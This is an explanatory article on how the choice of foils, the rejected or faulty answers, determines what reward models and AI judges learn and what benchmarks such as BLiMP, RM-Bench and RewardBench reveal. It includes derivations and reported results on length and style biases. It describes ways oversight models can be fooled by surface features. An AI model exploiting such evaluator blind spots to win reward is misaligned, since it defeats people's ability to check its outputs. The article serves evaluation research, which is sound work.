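# How the choice of foils shapes what an AI evaluator checks

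## What a foil is and why it decides what gets checked

An AI evaluator is a model that scores, ranks or flags the output of another model. Developers rely on evaluators because language models produce far more text than people can read. A reward model is an evaluator that gives each answer a number. It learns from preferences, which record the answer a person or another model chose as the better of two. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict on one or more answers. An evaluator used to train, select or supervise an AI system is also an oversight model, and the errors it misses can end up in that system's behaviour.

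Much of an evaluator's training and testing consists of comparing a good answer with a foil, an alternative that the evaluator should rank lower or flag as faulty. Suppose someone asks a chatbot at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mont Blanc. The good answer is about 85 °C. A foil might give 100 °C, the right temperature with a wrong explanation, or an unrelated recipe. Ranking the good answer above the recipe shows that an evaluator can tell an answer from a non-answer, but not whether it would notice a mistake about air pressure.

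### Where the comparisons occur

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model's training data usually consist of prompts with two completions each, one chosen and one rejected (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The rejected completion is the foil.

Tests work in much the same way. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models in which most items put one correct answer next to three wrong ones. The evaluator passes such an item if it picks the correct answer, and a random guess has a 25% chance of passing.

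Evaluators also compare answers when they are in use. In best-of-n sampling, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) study among other methods in *Helping or Herding?*, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other answers serve as foils, though nobody designed them to, because the reward model has to detect whatever separates the best answer from these particular alternatives. The same researchers also asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, which of two answers was better, presenting them in both orders to guard against a preference for one position.

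Several research traditions have names for deliberately built comparisons. A minimal pair is two items that differ only in the respect that makes one right and the other wrong. A contrast set is a test item together with slightly edited versions of it, some of which have a different correct label. A hard negative is a foil that is difficult for the evaluator to tell from the good answer. A counterfactual rewrite is a version of an answer meant to change one attribute and keep everything else the same. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses three counterfactual rewrites of each chosen answer. One comparison tests whether a reward model favours length when the content is equal, and another tests whether it scores an off-topic answer lower, even if that answer is longer or more polished.

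### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item i has a strength p_i above zero, and that i beats j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). A reward can be any number, positive or negative, so the usual step is to write the strength as e^r, where r is the reward. Dividing top and bottom by the strength of the first item then gives

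P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid turns a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Zhao (2026) describes this in *From Approximation to Emergence* as logistic regression on reward differences. Other losses compare one good answer with many foils at once, but the pairwise case is enough to show the principle.

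The effect of the foils is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a version of the model that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces back to work by Springall in 1973. Let x(a) be the list of an answer's features and w the list of weights, so that r(a) = w · x(a). If a is the chosen answer and b the foil, the difference in reward is

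m = w · (x(a) − x(b)),

and training tries to raise log P, which is log sigmoid(m). The slope of log sigmoid(m) with respect to m is 1 − sigmoid(m), or 1 − P. The slope of m with respect to the weights is x(a) − x(b). By the chain rule the gradient is the product of the two:

gradient of log P = (1 − P) × (x(a) − x(b)).

Each training step moves the weights in this direction. The factor 1 − P only sets the size of the step, which is small when the evaluator already ranks the pair correctly with confidence and large when it gets the pair wrong. The direction comes entirely from the difference between the two answers' features. If both answers have the same value for a feature, that difference is zero and the pair doesn't change the feature's weight. If this is true of every pair in the training set, the weight keeps its initial value.

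Whatever both answers share therefore cancels out, including any faults. If the chosen answer and the foil contain the same invented citation, training on that pair does not teach the evaluator to penalize invented citations. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derive a related result in *Selective Tie Learning*. When two answers agree on every feature that matters and differ only in irrelevant ones, the gradient on the weights for the features that matter is exactly zero.

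Zhao proves that adding any constant to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. The rewards therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but the comparisons don't determine whether even the best answer is acceptable.

Shared traits cancel less cleanly in a neural network, because features can interact. For example, politeness might count for more in a correct answer than in a wrong one, and it would then affect the difference in reward even if both answers were equally polite. The features may also change during training. The linear result is therefore a first approximation, and its accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

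### An example with three features

Suppose an evaluator has three features, each either 0 or 1, for whether an answer is correct, whether it is long, and whether it is polite. All the weights start at zero. Every chosen answer in the training set is correct and long, every foil is wrong and short, and all of them are polite, so the difference in features is (1, 1, 0) for every pair. At the start P is 50%, so with a step size of 1 the weights move to (0.5, 0.5, 0). That brings P to 73%, and the next step takes the weights to about (0.77, 0.77, 0). The weights on correctness and length grow together because every pair differs in both, and the weight on politeness stays at zero because no pair differs in it.

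Some steps later, the weights reach (2, 2, 0). On pairs like those in the training set, the difference in reward is 4, and the evaluator gives the chosen answer a probability of 98%. When a short correct answer is paired with a long wrong one, the difference in features is (1, −1, 0), the difference in reward is 2 − 2 = 0, and the evaluator gives the correct answer 50%. More training pairs of the old kind would not help, since they raise both weights equally. Training on one pair of the new kind moves the weights by (0.5, −0.5, 0), to (2.5, 1.5, 0), and raises the short correct answer's probability to 73%.

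Real preference data have a milder form of the same problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer answers are chosen disproportionately often, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the same answers but gave less weight to training pairs with a longer chosen answer and more to pairs with a longer foil. This raised a reward model's accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models.

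Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the example in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the case they analyse, where preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features, the gradient has the form given above, up to a constant. Early in training, 1 − P is about one half for every pair, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature. Any feature that differs on average between chosen answers and foils therefore gains weight at once, whether or not it is relevant. An irrelevant feature whose average difference is zero can also end up with weight if its differences are correlated with those of the relevant features. More data from the same source does not remove the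 effect. Neither does better labelling, since the effect occurs even when every label matches the true quality of the answers, as a post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, points out.

The researchers then tried this on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained to choose the better of two hotels from their descriptions. Attributes such as price, distance and rating decided which was better, while irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees were almost perfectly correlated with quality. The trained model chose correctly 92% of the time on new pairs of the same kind. Accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant details were no longer correlated with quality, and to 64% when the correlation was reversed. In a separate experiment with a small neural network and artificial features, accuracy under the reversed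 correlation was about 25%, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. These correlations are stronger than one would expect between, say, length and quality in ordinary data, so drops this large are probably not typical. The direction of the effect agrees with the linear theory, even though the theory does not strictly apply in this setting.

### How the score depends on the foils

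Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, do without the linear reward. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the chosen answers come from one distribution, p+, and the foils come independently from another, p−. Then the reward that fits the comparisons exactly is

r(y) = log( p+(y) / p−(y) ).

A fitted evaluator's preference for an answer depends as much on how common that answer is among the foils as on how common it is among the chosen answers. Suppose that answers vary only in length, and that 90% of the chosen answers are long but only 30% of the foils are. The evaluator then prefers a long answer to a short one with probability 95%. If 90% of the foils were long instead, and the chosen answers stayed the same, that probability would drop to 50%.

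This result guarantees recovery of the right preferences only for pairs of answers that are compared in the data. The formula also assumes that the chosen answer and the foil are independent, which is false when one is an edit of the other, as in most minimal pairs. The Bradley-Terry model may then describe the data poorly, and training finds only the closest fit.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained four reward models of the same kind, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset, and tested them all on one test set. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 82%. The most accurate model was trained on the dataset that shared its source with the test set, and the two least accurate were trained on datasets that focus on safety. The datasets differ in their prompts and good answers as well as their foils, so it is unclear how much of the difference in accuracy is due to the foils.

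A reward model normally begins as a pretrained language model, and that starting model can determine preferences that the pairs leave open. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and needed roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the Gemma and Llama models close together on such values. Even then, models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Since the gap between Gemma and Llama did narrow, ordinary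 preference pairs must carry some information about such values, but apparently not much.

The three-feature evaluator can show the same inheritance if its politeness weight starts at 3 instead of 0. Training on the pairs doesn't change that weight, and at weights (2, 2, 3) the evaluator gives a curt correct answer only a 27% chance of being preferred to a polite wrong one of the same length.

### What a passed test rules out

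The same logic applies to a test, even though a test has no gradient. A foil set is a list of comparisons, and many different decision rules may get all of them right. When an evaluator passes, we can eliminate only the rules that would have failed. The table shows the probability that each of three evaluators gives to the correct answer in three kinds of comparison.

| Weights (correct, long, polite) | Long correct against short wrong | Long correct against long wrong | Short correct against long wrong |
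|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| (2, 2, 0) | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 4, 0) | 98% | 50% | 2% |

A test made only of the comparisons in the first column gives all three the same result, including the one that ignores correctness. Adding ten thousand more of these comparisons would make the score more precise but would not distinguish the three. A few comparisons from the last column would be enough to do that.

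Eisenstein and colleagues observed this in actual reward models. For each task and model size, they trained 25 that differed only in the random seeds of their pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point at every size. But when the reward models had to pick the best of 16 new answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Some of that disagreement is surely harmless, since the top few of 16 answers may be about equally good. But some of it matters, because the answers that one model ranked first received markedly lower scores from models with a different pretraining run. The held-out test had not distinguished between several rules that rank new answers differently.

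Foils that are too easy have this effect in training as well as in testing. Zhao notes that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about refusals or format and little about subtle truthfulness.

### A missing comparison and a missing ability

A gap in the foils differs from a gap in the evaluator's abilities. If none of an evaluator's features track correctness, it can't check correctness, and no choice of foils will help. The evaluator with weights (2, 2, 0) does track correctness. It gives the correct answer a probability of 88% when both answers are long, and falls to chance only when length favors the wrong answer. Different foils would have fixed this with the same three features. Something similar seems to be true of the hotel experiment, where adding pairs of about equally good hotels to the training data raised accuracy in the reversed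 condition from 64% to 87%. The small language model could evidently use price and rating more than it had been.

An evaluator that lacks an ability needs a stronger model or tools such as a search engine, while a missing comparison calls for new foils. It can be hard to tell from a single bad score which problem caused it. An evaluator that does poorly when short correct answers are paired with long wrong ones may be unable to recognize correct answers, or may recognize them but still favor longer ones. Comparing answers of equal length helps distinguish the two cases.

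An evaluator can also catch errors that its foils leave out, because a judge built on a strong language model has learned a great deal in pretraining that no foil set covers. If no foil in a benchmark contains an invented citation, a judge that scores 95% on that benchmark may catch every invented citation or none.

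## Choosing the difference that each pair isolates

Someone who wants to know whether an evaluator catches invented citations needs comparisons in which an invented citation decides which answer is better. The simplest such comparison is a minimal pair, which keeps everything else in the two answers the same. Contrast sets and crossed designs add more versions of the same item, because an evaluator can get a single pair right for the wrong reason.

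### Minimal pairs

The idea comes from linguistics, where "bat" and "pat" show that English treats b and p as different sounds. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) uses it to test language models on English grammar. The dataset has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and each set covers one narrow contrast. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". For every set, linguists wrote a template that fixes the order of the phrases, and a script filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries. The two sentences in a pair are equally long and differ in at most one vocabulary entry. The script sometimes produced odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in the pair are then equally odd.

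The score comes from the language model's own probabilities. Most such models predict each word from the words before it, so the log-probability of a sentence is a sum:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …

The model gets the pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher total, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The test doesn't require asking the model which sentence is grammatical. In the example, "The cats" adds the same amount to both totals, so the result depends on the verb and what follows it.

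Twenty crowd workers faced the same choice for five pairs from each set. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual workers agreed 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, the best model that Warstadt and colleagues tested, scored 81.5%. The workers saw only 335 of the 67,000 pairs, so this checked the templates more than the individual sentences.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why the two sentences have to match so closely. In their model, a speaker has a message m in mind and makes a grammatical error in expressing it with a small probability ε. If K different errors are possible, the correct sentence has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε), and a sentence with one particular error has about P(m) × ε(1 − ε)/K. Subtracting the logarithms gives

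log P(correct) − log P(faulty) ≈ log(K/ε).

When both sentences express the same message, its probability cancels, just as shared features cancel in the Bradley-Terry gradient. If they suggest different messages, m and m′, the term log P(m) − log P(m′) remains and can outweigh the grammar. For example, "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia", so a model that fails this pair may still have learned the rule.

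### What a correct choice leaves open

A model can correctly prefer "The sisters bake" to "The sisters bakes" by matching the verb to the nearest noun. That rule fails on "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", where the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2's accuracy was 22 points lower on sentences with such a distracting noun, so its accuracy on the short pairs had overstated how well it handled agreement.

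BLiMP's sets on "that" and question words like "what" provide another example. The models mostly rejected sentences like "Brett knew what many waiters find soup", where "find" has an extra object, but did badly on ones like "Brett knew that many waiters find", where the object is missing. Both errors break the same rule about how "what" relates to the gap after the verb, so a model that had learned the rule should have caught both. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that one needs several sets to say anything about a grammatical concept. Presumably, if an evaluator prefers a real citation to an invented one in a single kind of pair, one also needs other kinds to tell whether it checks citations in general.

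A correct choice also doesn't show that the evaluator could judge either item alone. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, recall the objection that people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without seeing a corrected version next to it. Hu and colleagues reply that one should not expect a single probability threshold to separate good sentences from bad ones, since messages differ so much in probability. That is a fair defence of the method as a test of grammar, but less so as a test of a monitor, which often has to decide whether to flag a single output. Suppose an evaluator scores the good and bad answers to one question 5 and 4, and those to another question 2 and 1. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold would either let a bad answer through or flag a good one.

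### Larger and more varied sets

BLiMP covers many rules in one language. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) covered only agreement in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, but in 101 languages. They took real sentences from treebanks, which are collections of text with grammatical annotation, and automatically replaced a verb or participle with a form that disagrees with the subject. This gave 128,321 pairs.

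An automatic edit may fail to produce an error. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a singular verb, so making the verb singular leaves a correct sentence, and a model that chose it would lose the point unfairly. Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted how often subjects and verbs agree in the treebanks. When the subject comes first, plural subjects have plural verbs 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% of the time in Turkish. For each language, they dropped any type of agreement whose rate was significantly below 90%.

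They also found that models were more likely to choose wrongly when the correct verb form consisted of more tokens than the incorrect one. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A human reader would not notice a difference in token count, so a pair that is minimal for a person isn't always minimal for the model.

Whether agreement is the right thing to test is another matter. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, wrote 493 Romanian pairs by hand, covering 50 phenomena, many of which MultiBLiMP leaves out. At least 50 native speakers judged every pair, and they chose the intended sentence 96% of the time where one of the two was meant to be ungrammatical. EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, scored 96% on MultiBLiMP's Romanian pairs but 82% on the handwritten ones. Anyone who had only the first figure would think that the model had nearly mastered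 Romanian grammar. (Such human checks are expensive, and *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns against the obvious substitute.)

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's template sentences for having little structural variety and often implausible meanings. Both sentences in a pair share the implausible meaning, so it favors neither, but the test then covers sentences unlike those the model will usually process.

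### Contrast sets

In the boiling-point example, an evaluator that always prefers the lower temperature ranks 85 °C above 100 °C and passes. If we change the question to ask about sea level, 100 °C becomes the right answer and the evaluator fails. The second item is useful because it is very similar to the first but has the opposite verdict.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, gave this idea a general definition. Let x be an item from a test set and d a measure of the distance between items. The local decision boundary around x is the set

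{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

meaning all the items within a distance ε of x, each with its correct label y′. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that the new labels differ from the original one. In practice the researchers had no formula for d and left it to experts to judge what counts as a small change.

The experts were mostly the people who had built the original datasets. They listed the abilities that a dataset was supposed to test, then edited items from it to test those abilities. In a dataset about the order of events, for example, one sentence said that an officer followed a normal progression "once she was picked" as an astronaut. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand edits took 17 to 50 hours. The experts did not look for edits that fooled a particular model, because this would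 have tailored the sets to that model's quirks.

Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. Suppose an evaluator gets 34 of 40 items right across ten sets of four, an accuracy of 85%. If the six errors fall in six different sets, only four sets are free of errors and consistency is 40%. If the errors all fall in two sets, consistency is 80%.

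Some of the gap between the two measures follows from arithmetic. An evaluator that is right 85% of the time, with random errors, would get all four items right in about 52% of sets (0.85⁴), or 27% with eight items per set. Consistency scores are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different set sizes, and it helps to know what score random errors would produce.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each. Scores fell by 5 to 26 points. The table gives four of the results.

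| Task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is a sentence true of two images? (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions about numbers and events in a passage (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| What does a prepositional phrase modify? (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The first and last rows both come from sets with one original item and one edit, so their consistency can be roughly compared with what independent errors would give. For film reviews, independent errors would give 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, which is about the actual figure. For prepositional phrases they would give 30%, well above the actual 17.3%, because the model tended to be right on one member of a pair when it was wrong on the other. A model that ignores the edit would be expected to do this. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders",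 the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". According to the researchers, the model mostly chose based on the words before the phrase, whatever the phrase contained.

The edited items were harder, which explains some of the drop in the models' scores but probably not most of it. When the researchers tested each other on four of the datasets, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

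These models are old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) applies the method to detecting misogyny in mixed Hindi and English, where the same slur may be an insult in one sentence and condemned by the writer in the next. Simple classifiers had accuracies of 68% to 93% and consistencies of at most 82%. A strong language model got all 416 items right. Such a set can still expose a weak evaluator, but it no longer distinguishes between strong ones.

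Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal wrong decisions near an item, but even a perfect score can't show that all of a model's decisions there are right, because nobody can write out every nearby item.

### Crossing errors with style

Contrast sets work well against a shortcut when the right edit makes that shortcut give the wrong answer. Length and formatting can be tested more systematically by writing both the good answer and the foil in several styles and comparing every combination. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this for reward models in *RM-Bench*. They objected to the common practice of taking good answers from a strong language model and foils from a weak one, because a reward model could then succeed by recognizing the strong model's style.

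One of their examples concerns Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer received 4.66. If we read these as Bradley-Terry rewards, the correct answer has a 50% chance of being preferred to the short wrong answer and a 46% chance of being preferred to the long one. So the error barely changed the reward, and the added length raised it. A minimal pair would not have revealed the effect of length.

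RM-Bench has more than 1,300 prompts about chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all the correct answers and most of the faulty ones. For the 284 prompts that a model should refuse, an uncensored version of Llama wrote the faulty answer. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers so that each has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Three correct versions and three faulty ones make nine pairings. A pairing is easy if the correct answer has the richer style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the faulty answer has the richer style.

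An evaluator that always prefers the richer style, and chooses at random when the styles are the same, would have the following accuracy in the nine pairings.

| | Faulty, concise | Faulty, detailed | Faulty, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | 50% (normal) | 0% (hard) | 0% (hard) |
| **Correct, detailed** | 100% (easy) | 50% (normal) | 0% (hard) |
| **Correct, with Markdown** | 100% (easy) | 100% (easy) | 50% (normal) |

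It scores 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard ones. Its average is 50%, the same as that of an evaluator that guesses every time, but the two would affect a language model trained with them very differently. The normal score indicates how well an evaluator recognizes errors when style doesn't help, and the gap between the easy and hard scores indicates how much style affects its verdicts.

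### What reward models score

The next table compares this imaginary evaluator with real ones. The Skywork and SOLAR figures are from the original RM-Bench paper, and the Gemma figures are from the reweighting experiment in *Patterning in Practice*. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) used Phi-3.5-mini to compare a new way of condensing a reward model's reading of a text into one number with the usual method, which uses only the last token.

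| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers richer style | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted pairs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, last token | 79.1 | 60.2 | 34.7 | 58.0 |
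| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge | 92.2 | 66.0 | 21.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 |

Most of these models score below chance on hard pairs. The overall score can hide large changes in the hard and easy scores. Reweighting the pairs raised Gemma's hard score by 14 points and lowered its easy score by as much, while the overall score hardly changed. With Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge raised the overall score by almost 2 points but lowered the hard score by almost 14. Choosing between those two versions by overall score would therefore favor the one that style influences more.

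SOLAR does better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests that it favors plainer answers. So "easy" and "hard" describe how difficult the pairs are for an evaluator with the usual bias, not for every evaluator.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on the hard pairs. Its five reward models scored between 45% and 60%, and between 54% and 67% after the researchers edited each model's final layer to make it less sensitive to traits like length and confidence. One of them, InternLM2-7B, scored 58% before the edit, compared with 45% in the original RM-Bench results, so the two papers probably calculate the score differently. The higher figures are therefore not good evidence of progress since 2024.

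RM-Bench's styles are also less cleanly separated than the nine pairings suggest. It has no short Markdown answers, and its Markdown versions are longer than the plain ones. In mathematics, correct answers average 720 tokens with Markdown and 500 without, so the design can't fully separate a preference for formatting from a preference for length. In chat, the detailed faulty answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so an evaluator that prefers longer answers would lean slightly toward the faulty one even in some of the "normal" pairs. GPT-4o produced the concise versions by summarizing the longer ones, and a summary of a faulty answer may leave out the fault.

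RM-Bench tested whether these scores predict how well language models perform after being trained with the reward models. Using four reward models and tests of mathematics, code and safety, it found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, an older benchmark. This is mildly encouraging for the crossed design, but four reward models are too few to settle the question.

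### One foil or three

*RewardBench* (2024) has a simpler format. Each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected answer, and the evaluator passes if it scores the chosen answer higher. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 2,984 cases across chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Each pair appears in only one combination of styles, so if an evaluator passes, we can't tell whether the style helped.

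Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. Having three foils instead of one would lower scores even if the foils were no harder. If an evaluator has an independent 90% chance of ranking the correct answer above each foil, it ranks that answer above all three only 73% of the time. The real effect of the format is probably smaller, because the three comparisons share the same correct answer and their results are likely to be correlated.

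The foils differ by domain. In the factuality domain, some contain subtle errors that a language model was told to make. In the precise-instructions domain, they break a rule such as "answer without the letter u". In the "focus" domain, they are off-topic or unresponsive because a language model wrote them in reply to a slightly altered prompt. The last domain, "ties", has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The evaluator should rank every right answer above every wrong one, and the score also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

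Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.2% on RewardBench 2's focus domain, but only 42.5% on its precise instructions domain and 46.6% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. The model is very good at rejecting answers to the wrong question, but poor at rejecting a faulty answer that looks better than the correct one. The two benchmarks also gave different results for the reweighted Gemma model. Reweighting raised its score on the hard pairs by 14 points, while its RewardBench 2 score barely changed, falling by 1.4 points.

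### Matching the design to the error

Minimal pairs suit errors that one can add to a good answer without changing much else, such as a wrong number, an invented citation or a bug in a line of code. If the evaluator fails on such a pair, there are few possible explanations. The pairs are also easy enough to make that one can produce many kinds, which BLiMP's results suggest is necessary.

Some answers are faulty only in context, and a contrast set is better for these. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but it should answer someone who asks how to kill an enemy in a video game. An evaluator that always prefers refusals would get full marks on a test made only of dangerous requests. RM-Bench includes both kinds of request. In *Patterning in Practice*, the reweighting that improved the hard score also made the score on harmless requests collapse, and the paper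 traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs. The collapse was visible only because RM-Bench reports the two kinds of request separately.

A crossed design is worth the extra work when one already suspects that a particular trait makes the error harder to notice. It doesn't help with traits that nobody thought to vary, and the number of texts and pairings grows quickly. Three styles require six texts and give nine pairings per prompt. If each style also came in a confident and a hesitant tone, there would be twelve texts and 36 pairings.

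Choosing among four answers resembles best-of-n sampling more closely than choosing between two does, so it may be the better test for an evaluator that will be used for such sampling. But if the evaluator picks a wrong answer, finding out which feature of that answer led to the choice takes further comparisons.

A test can also combine these designs. A test for invented citations might start with pairs of answers that differ only in one reference, which is real in the good answer and invented in the foil. An evaluator might still reward answers for having many references, so the next step would be to write two versions of each answer, one with a single reference and one with five. The most informative of the four pairings would then be the good answer with its single real reference against the foil with five, one of them invented.

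## Getting wrong answers from planted errors and from real mistakes

A test for invented citations needs answers that contain them. There are three ways to get these answers. One is to create a planted error by replacing a real reference in a good answer with an invented one. Another is to tell a language model to write a worse answer, for instance one that cites sources that don't exist. The third is to collect answers in which a model invented a citation on its own. These natural errors are the kind an evaluator has to catch in practice, so the first two methods produce substitutes for them.

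### Cost, labels and omissions

Planting errors is the easiest way to get wrong answers. A rule such as "shift the year by one" takes almost no work to apply and can turn every good answer with a date into a foil. A language model can also plant errors that no simple rule describes, such as a sentence that contradicts a paper's main claim. Either way, the builder knows where the error is and what the right version looks like, so the label "wrong" is fairly reliable. But a planted change doesn't always make an answer wrong. Swapping a count for a count of distinct values, for example, changes nothing if the data have no duplicates. Planting also leaves out every kind of error that the builder didn't think of.

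Telling a model to answer badly costs about as much and takes less planning, because the model chooses the error. Some of RewardBench 2's factuality foils come from such instructions. The label is less certain, since the model may make a mistake so slight that the answer is still acceptable, or may change several things at once. The method also leaves out the mistakes models make when they are meant to answer correctly, which can look quite different.

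Nobody has to write natural errors, but someone has to find them and establish that they are errors. A collection of them leaves out whatever nobody noticed, which can be a lot. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to point out problems in answers, on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique rated them similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The two groups of answers are not quite comparable, because CriticGPT had picked out the first. Still, a set of natural errors built from the original ratings would have missed all of these errors.

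### Detection rates on planted and natural errors

In an October 2026 audit, *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali measured both planted errors and real mistakes on the same system, a product that answers questions about a database. A language model, GPT-5.1, translates each question into SQL, the standard database query language, then runs the query and writes up the result. The system gives each answer a confidence score and uses it to decide whether to show the answer, show it with a warning or withhold it. The score combines fixed rules, the verdicts of a smaller model acting as judge, and the agreement among five separate attempts at the question.

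The researchers took answers labelled as correct and planted eight kinds of error in them, 60 of each. If the error changed the query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new results, so that the text matched the faulty data. They also rescored the unaltered answers as controls. Fixed rules are meant to catch the first four kinds of error in the table, and the judge is meant to catch the last four.

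| Planted error | How it was made | Withheld | Controls withheld | Newly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake table | Rename a table to one that doesn't exist | 100% | 35.0% | 39 of 39 |
| Bad join | Link two tables by columns with little overlap | 100% | 36.7% | 38 of 38 |
| Stand-in value | Put a placeholder code such as −1 among the results | 100% | 40.0% | 36 of 36 |
| Wrong number | Change a number in the written answer | 100% | 40.0% | 36 of 36 |
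| Wrong time window | Shift a date or year by one year | 90.0% | 41.7% | 32 of 35 |
| Wrong aggregate | Swap sum and average, or count and distinct count | 75.0% | 38.3% | 26 of 37 |
| Reversed intent | Swap highest and lowest, or reverse a comparison | 75.0% | 33.3% | 29 of 40 |
| Partial answer | Drop half the rows or the last column | 70.0% | 33.3% | 28 of 40 |

The "withheld" column overstates how well the system catches planted errors, because the system had already withheld a third or more of these answers before anyone altered them. In most of those cases, the judge had objected to an unsupported remark next to a correct result, such as a claim that something "appears frequently" when the data held a single count. For wrong aggregates, the system withheld 45 of the 60 altered answers, but it had also withheld 23 of the 60 originals, so a system that ignored the planted errors would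 still have scored 38%. The last column counts only the answers that the system would otherwise have shown. By that measure, the system withheld 26 of 37 wrong aggregates, or 70%.

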